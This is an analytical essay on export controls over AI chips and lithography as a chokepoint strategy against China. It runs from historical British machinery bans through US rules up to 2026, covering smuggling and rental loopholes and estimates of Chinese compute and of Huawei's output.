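# Chokepoint strategy: controlling chips and lithography to shape AI races

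## What a chokepoint is and why chips became one

In a chokepoint strategy, a state or group of allies tries to slow a rival by controlling an input that the rival needs and cannot soon replace. In artificial intelligence, that input is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute comes from advanced chips, which are made in a handful of factories that depend on machines from even fewer firms. The best known is the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The main example of the strategy is the export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 and has revised several times since.

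An input is a chokepoint when a rival needs it, few suppliers make it, replacing it would take years, and the states that control it can police its flow. Ordinary trade dependence usually doesn't meet all these conditions. A country that imports all its wheat needs wheat, but it can buy from another supplier next month. A general embargo stops most trade to hurt the whole economy, whereas a chokepoint strategy leaves most trade alone and relies on the lack of one input to hold back everything that depends on it.

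*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a stricter definition from Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding. They look for concentrated foreign suppliers, "low price elasticity" of both supply and demand, and broad, ongoing flows of goods. Low elasticity means that a higher price brings in few new sellers and leads few buyers to do without. Ongoing flows matter because a ban doesn't affect goods already delivered. It works best on goods that a rival has to keep buying.

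Political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states come to hold such power with a theory they call "weaponized interdependence". For efficiency, firms tend to route their business through a few well-connected hubs, and newcomers join the hubs that others already use. Nobody designs the resulting network as a weapon, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can cut a rival off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, the panopticon effect. SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send payment instructions, served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its European allies could read its traffic and also shut a country's banks out of it. On the internet, Washington could collect information from the American firms at the centre but had no domestic institutions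 for excluding other states. To cut others off, a state therefore needs suitable institutions as well as hubs on its territory, and when the hubs sit in several countries, those countries have to act together.

Farrell and Newman tested the idea on finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing, so applying it to chips is an extension. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition by the "bargaining advantage" it gives. A bargaining threat succeeds when the target gives way and the supplier relents. Much of the case for chip controls has a different aim, denial, which needs no concession from the target and works for as long as the target lacks the input. A state that stops selling also loses much of its view of who buys and in what quantity.

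### A chokepoint that failed

Britain tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Textile machinery looked like a good chokepoint at first because foreign mills wanted it and Britain had a long lead in making it.

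The technology spread abroad anyway. English mills began using the water frame, a cotton-spinning machine, in 1769. It had reached France by 1779 and the Netherlands by 1785, as Duncan Weldon recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*. Samuel Slater, who had learned the machine as an apprentice in Derbyshire, posed as a farmer to emigrate at 21. By 1793 he was running a mill in New England, largely on the British model.

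Slater carried the skill without the machine, which worked much better than importing a machine without the skill. A spinning mule (a later type of spinning machine) reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. British experts disagreed about what a copyist needed. In evidence to Parliament in the 1820s, London engineers thought the French could build the new machines from encyclopaedia drawings, while manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought they would need a full-size example. Jeremy suspects that the Londoners, who had pioneered precision metal-cutting tools, overrated rivals who did not yet have them.

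The export ban was also hard to enforce. When the Earl of Dalhousie moved its repeal in August 1843, he told the Lords that exporters shipped machines in detached pieces, each legal by itself. One witness had boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle that way, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debate. Smugglers could buy insurance against discovery, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*. Even when the ban kept machines in the country, the people who made them left. An MP complained in 1826, in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, that French agents were in the country recruiting workmen.

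Meanwhile foreigners learned to build their own machines. In the 1843 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, the minister moving repeal of the export ban said that foreign manufacturers who relied on smuggled English machines had once paid 50% more than their British competitors. Now that Belgium had its own workshops, they paid 20 to 30% more. By his figures, Belgian machine exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a boom year and the five-year average was £146,000. He also estimated that machinery made up so little of the cost of cloth that free export would change foreign producers' costs by half a percent at most. If he was right, the ban restricted an input that had little effect on the final price.

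These speakers wanted repeal, so they had reason to make the law look hopeless. The Earl of Stanhope answered that the government could enforce it by making machine makers report their customers. Still, *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), which draws on the Board of Trade's own papers, also describes a policy that grew more contradictory and less enforceable. Weldon reports a consensus among economic historians that the restrictions raised the cost of copying Britain and delayed it. The ban probably slowed Britain's rivals for a while, but it failed as a lasting barrier because a good mechanic could replace the restricted input and customs officers could not police it. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the one on machinery in 1843.

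### The supply chain of an AI chip

A chip factory is much harder to copy than a cotton mill. Nvidia, the American firm whose processors dominate AI, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers rely on specialised design software, which CSET lists among the inputs China could buy only from the United States and its allies.

Fabrication, the making of the chip itself, happens mainly at TSMC in Taiwan. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the processes used for Nvidia's chips as tailored to them. Few firms can do this work. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) counts 94 chipmakers in 2019 with current or planned capacity at 180 nanometres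 or below, a level the industry first mass-produced twenty years earlier. It counts three at 5 nanometres: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea, and Intel of the United States, which had not yet reached that level. A factory for the most advanced chips already cost more than $10 billion.

Inside the factory, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The finest detail that the machine can print in one pass follows a standard formula,

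$$d = k \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

where $d$ is half the distance between neighbouring lines, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $\mathrm{NA}$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and $k$ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single pass.

Immersion DUV, the most advanced form of the older deep ultraviolet lithography, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture (NA) to about 1.35, which gives a theoretical resolution limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV, or extreme ultraviolet lithography, uses 13.5-nanometre light, so its limit is about 10 nanometres even at a much lower NA of 0.33. Generation labels no longer correspond to any of these distances, which is why either machine can make a "7-nanometre" chip. A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns by splitting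 one layer into several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory gets fewer good chips for its money.

Only ASML sells EUV machines. ASML and Japan's Nikon sell immersion DUV machines, which China is also trying to build. CSET called lithography the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply chain. It called etching, deposition and process control, where American and Japanese firms lead, secondary chokepoints. It judged that China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade because it lacks skilled labour, the technology is complex and the incumbents are entrenched.

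The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The last step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does much of it for Nvidia. Packaging has become more important as processors have grown. Nvidia's designs were approaching the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and in 2024 the company began joining several pieces of silicon into a single processor.

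No country controls this whole chain. The United States is strong in design and several kinds of tools, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea for most memory. This fits Farrell and Newman's case of hubs scattered across jurisdictions. CSET warned that without coordination China might buy from non-American firms, which would hurt American industry and barely reduce China's access. It singled out Taiwan as a possibly reluctant partner.

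### Deny the tools, sell the chips

Two and a half years before the American controls of October 2022, Khan and Flynn worked out how a chokepoint strategy for chips might work. They started with chipmaking tools, which account for up to 80% of the cost of building a chip factory. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world market for these tools, and China made about 2%. The Chinese government was spending heavily on chips, but mostly on factories filled with imported tools. By 2017, one state fund had spent $12.7 billion, 65% of it on factories and 8% on tools and materials.

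Khan and Flynn proposed that the three countries refuse to sell China the tools for making chips at 45 nanometres and below, prioritising lithography tools. China had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but only 3% after an adjustment that gives more weight to advanced chips. As the tools it had already imported wore out, its share of raw capacity would fall by nearly a third, to 10.6%, and its adjusted share by over nine tenths, to 0.2%.

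The 0.2% figure is what would remain if China lost all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below. It is based on the assumption that China can neither replace the tools nor keep the old ones running, which is the point in dispute.

Khan and Flynn also wanted the democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use and to refuse only military and surveillance buyers, a part of the proposal that is often overlooked. A Chinese company that can buy the best foreign processors has little reason to pay for worse domestic ones, and without those customers a domestic chipmaker has less money and less practice. CSET recommended the same combination. Selling chips also preserves leverage, because the democracies could still cut off sales later. Khan and Flynn expected little long-run harm to the toolmakers, because the world would want as many chips as before and factories elsewhere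 would buy the machines that China could not.

This would have addressed China's commercial motive for building its own industry, but not its political one. Khan and Flynn themselves describe a Communist Party seeking chip independence by 2030, at a time when China could still buy most foreign chips freely. Britain, too, had sold its yarn and cloth while holding back its machines, and the minister of 1843 conceded that other countries were "determined to manufacture for themselves". Open sales of chips would probably have slowed substitution, but it is hard to believe that they would have stopped it.

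### From chips to AI

Khan and Flynn were writing about advanced chips in general, for weapons and surveillance as well as AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating compute as the input to control in AI. It compares compute with the other technical inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost while the original owner keeps it, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time.

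*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes compute as detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical good. Compute is also quantifiable in operations per second, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. It matters a great deal to the result of training, too. The paper says the compute behind leading AI systems grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, which works out to a doubling roughly every five and a half months.

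Sastry and colleagues were writing about governance broadly, including a government's oversight of its own companies, and some of their analysis applies poorly to a rival state. A regulator can require domestic firms, but not Chinese ones, to report their chips, and a chip is hard to take back once it has crossed the border. They also warn that better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given result, and that controls encourage their targets to evade them or build a separate supply chain. They cite the American export controls as proof that governments already govern compute, but explicitly decline to call them wise or effective.

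Put together, the case for a chokepoint strategy in AI rests on four premises:

1. **Access can be denied.** The supplier states have to agree on what to withhold and then keep it from arriving through smugglers, third countries or rented computers abroad.
2. **The input cannot be replaced soon.** Substitution here means either making the denied input at home or finding a way to need less of it.
3. **Less compute means slower AI.** A shortage has to show up in what the rival's models can do or in how widely it can use them, and not only in its count of chips.
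4. **The lead gained is worth the reaction it provokes.** The rival can retaliate with chokepoints of its own, allies can resent their lost sales, and a lead of some months is worth little to a state that has no use for the time.

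## How the United States restricts chips and chipmaking machines

Three weeks before the first controls, the White House announced a change of aim. The United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, an approach that Sullivan (2022) called a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. Sullivan said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. If the limit on the chips China may buy stays fixed, instead of rising each year as American chips improve, the gap widens as the best chips get better.

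The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, issued the controls on 7 October 2022. Their official purpose is military. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), lists nuclear weapons design, missiles, military planning and mass surveillance, and treats AI as a means to these. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a wider policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill".

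The rule covers every buyer in China because narrower bans had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration banned Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. According to CSIS, shell companies bought the processors, and the military's National University of Defense Technology kept using them to build leading supercomputers. When the ban covers all of China, officials don't have to work out who a buyer really is.

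### What the 2022 rule covers

Sellers need a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, or a computer containing one. BIS reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", so in practice the requirement is a ban.

Restrictions on chipmaking tools depend largely on what the receiving factory makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the chips covered: logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. Licences for Chinese-owned factories that make these chips face a presumption of denial, while BIS decides case by case for foreign-owned factories. Sellers also need a licence for parts that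 would help China build its own chipmaking tools.

American staff also need a licence to support such factories. As CSIS explains, the suppliers' engineers are often on site to repair equipment and solve problems, so withdrawing them can hurt a factory that already has its machines.

The rule also covers some goods made outside the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip made abroad needs an American licence if its maker used certain American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory depends on American technology, so TSMC cannot make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer without risking its own supply of tools. CSET had worried that Taiwan might be a reluctant partner, but this rule let the United States restrict TSMC's sales without waiting for Taiwan to pass its own law.

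### Dutch and Japanese machines

For lithography, Washington relied more on its allies' own export laws. In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China's Communist Party. The ban has held, and the committee says China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. This is the clearest case of successful denial in this history. ASML was the only seller, the ban covered the whole country, and it began before ASML had delivered any EUV machines there, so China had none to repair or copy.

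Other tools were harder to withhold. BIS put the American tool controls into force at once, and later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese factories time to acquire key machines. The factories had longer than that before Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines that September, almost a year after the American rule.

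China kept buying the machines that remained legal. Its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and it spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. The committee blames rules that restrict many tools only when the buyer is a blacklisted or advanced factory. It cites press reports of a new 7-nanometre production line at Huali Microelectronics in Shanghai, which was not on the American blacklist. Inspectors who want to see where a machine ended up need Chinese permission, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them.

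The committee is arguing for tighter controls, but its sales figures still suggest that existing restrictions have not seriously limited access to DUV equipment. It supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend the restrictions on these tools to the whole country.

### How the chip limits work

The limit on chips started as a pair of conditions. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the official formula for TPP,

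$$\mathrm{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

where $M$ is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers already count this way, so TPP is just the advertised number of operations multiplied by the bit length. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by length roughly cancels this out. BIS gives the example that 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

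Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800, which has the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second, and legally sold it to China. It did much the same with the newer H100, making the H800 for China.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Export to China |
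|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until the October 2023 revision |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal at first, halted and released in 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Licences case by case from January 2026 |

According to CSIS, the link-speed condition was meant to spare powerful chips made for single computers, such as games consoles. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by weakening one feature. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link-speed test. Its revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent.

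The new test combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could join up many small, efficient chips that each stay below 4,800. A chip now needs a licence in any of these cases:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2;
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6.

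(The actual rule splits these into two tiers, with a density of 5.92 as the dividing line for chips below 4,800.)

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the export limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon is about the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. But TPP is a poor guide to the H20's usefulness, because its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the limits on processors ignore memory size and speed, although both matter greatly for AI. A separate 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own, but not HBM already packaged with a legal processor.

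By their count, the best chip available in the United States, Nvidia's B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export under these limits. Once Washington allowed exports of the H200, the gap fell to 3.54 times, the same as under the original 2022 rule. The gap in TPP per dollar was smaller, at 5.16 times with the H20 and 2.57 times with the H200. These ratios compare single chips and assume that the controls work. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more power and networking, so the gap in total compute can be smaller than the gap between chips.

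### Changes of course

Exporters have had to keep up with frequent rule changes. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies’ Export Controls*, count four far-reaching updates in the last months of the Biden administration alone. One was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and controlled exports of some trained models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

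The policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In November it also suspended for one year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip with over six times the TPP of the H20, in return for 25% of the sales.

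The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they leave. Resale from third countries still faces a presumption of denial.

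Beijing approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies. Chinese cloud providers reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more. These figures cover approvals and orders. Because an order still needs an American licence and a laboratory test before any chip arrives, the figures are better evidence of what both governments were willing to allow than of how many H200s China received.

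The United States failed to deny access partly by choice, because it could have kept the H200 under a presumption of denial and decided not to. A chokepoint restricts access only while the government controlling it is willing to use it.

### Chips that arrived anyway

The largest public estimate of leakage comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain and sells its data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An H100 uses somewhat under 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s. Newer chips draw more power, so there would be fewer of them, but each would do more computation.

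Their public evidence is trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, but not that they were illegal, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

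Nanos and colleagues answer with price data, which is much better evidence. Servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, since the January rule allows them to be exported only from the United States. But an average price is not enough to determine how many of the servers held restricted chips, or which ones.

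The trade data also cover only a small part of the total. The authors find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips per server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate has to come from earlier years, other routes or private data that outsiders cannot check. The authors believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. The estimate could be well off in either direction. Even if the true figure were half that, smuggling would be a major source of compute for China.

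Criminal cases give firmer evidence, but about much smaller amounts. In August 2025, for example, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports worth tens of millions of dollars. Because prosecutions cover only what investigators found, they are weak evidence of the total.

Restricted chips also came directly from a manufacturer, TSMC. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made component inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020. TSMC had made nearly three million of these components for another Chinese firm, Sophgo, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule that requires chip factories to presume an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

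### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting time on them in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, which equal about 80,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP).

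Renting chips gives a customer weaker access than owning them, because the provider can see who the customer is and a government can order the service stopped. While the service continues, though, the customer can train models on chips that the export controls were meant to deny it.

BIS restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster is more than a hundred times that threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data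 centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by splitting a customer's compute between them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening future supplies because it cannot easily take back chips that are already abroad.

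Suppliers reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia had told the firms that build its AI servers to stop shipping the servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. These are early reports, but they suggest that the rental business is easier to disrupt than smuggling, because it depends on large buildings, bank credit and a steady supply of new chips.

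The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce the rule but may not have wanted it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months.

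The legal basis is also weaker than it is for physical exports. The rule restricts supplying chips to a data centre but does not directly ban selling computing time. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", and the House committee wants Congress to give BIS explicit power over remote access. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

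## How far the shortage has slowed Chinese AI

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. That was roughly 1 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, where one H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

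China's 5% share excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. Nanos and colleagues estimate 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips, including some that arrived in 2026. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is roughly a million H100-equivalents. This would be about 5% of the 20 million in the world at the end of 2025, enough to double China's share, but at most 2.5% of the world stock at the end of 2026, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million this year.

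The newsletter article ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up everything Chinese companies can use, wherever it is:

| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
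| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world stock. A second ChinaTalk writer started from the computing needs of Chinese models and got nearly the same number, though ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within an order of magnitude. A newer estimate from Epoch AI, based on customs records and updated in November 2026, puts about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States.

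Rented chips are the largest part of ChinaTalk's count and the part that Washington can cut most easily. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, gave a forecast that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast is probably too high now, because the report appeared less than a month before the American rule on remote access took effect.

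### What Chinese factories can replace

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they will have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does roughly a seventh as much computation.

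By this measure, Huawei's newest chip is weaker than the one before it. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, while the 910C of 2025 is about three quarters as fast. Many 910Cs contained silicon made by TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Huawei also shrank the chip's two pieces of processor silicon from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Epoch's explanation is that larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, which makes them expensive on a less mature process. However, the 950 natively supports the short number formats that developers now use to save compute, an advantage that H100-equivalents don't capture.

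High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output even more than silicon does. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 probably use slower, cheaper memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms smuggled or stockpiled. Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

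To see what happens without foreign memory, Epoch compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The gap is the product of two ratios, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory:

$$73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \ \text{in 2026}, \qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100 \ \text{in 2028}$$

Memory becomes less of a problem as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands, but by then Nvidia's processors are further ahead. On this path, Huawei's output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, 1% of Nvidia's. That estimate is somewhat too low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's production and need no foreign HBM. At current volumes, they would add a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year, still a tiny number compared with Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030,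 Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

Chinese AI processors are weak mainly because SMIC has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Chinese firms make about five immersion DUV machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. Chinese engineers have demonstrated a 15-watt EUV light source, but ASML's production machines use several hundred watts. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, and mass production is probably three to five years away. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese machines to lift SMIC's limit before 2030.

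Huawei's other plan is to stack two layers of circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines that bond the layers fall outside the export controls, so this is a way around the lithography chokepoint. The difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random with density $D$, a piece of silicon with area $A$ is free of them with probability

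$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same defect density would mean that 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips do. A stack needs two working chips, so about half of the phone stacks and only about 1% of the large ones would work, even if the bonding never failed. Huawei is stacking phone chips first and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack denser silicon in 2028.

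Weak chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

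Forecasts made before 2026 underestimated how many chips Huawei would make and overestimated their quality. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made 800,000. Much of the extra volume came from TSMC silicon and Korean memory, so it is more a sign that export controls leaked than that China 
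replaced foreign parts with its own. The paper also said China might match Western memory speed within a generation. The fastest Ascend 950 moves 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300 and 22 for its Rubin. The paper's main forecast, that China would stay at least a generation behind, has held up. So far, so has CSET's prediction that China would go a decade without a competitive lithography industry.

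### Would selling more chips slow this down?

Khan and Flynn wanted sales of finished chips to China to continue so that Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay for domestic ones. Market shares seem to support their reasoning. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 90% before the controls to about 50% by May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom Blablová and Rahman cite. After Washington stopped sales of the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China.

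But Huawei struggles to make enough chips, and there is little sign that it lacks customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the dependence argument "flawed" because Chinese firms cannot meet even domestic demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia sale adds compute to China without reducing Huawei's sales.

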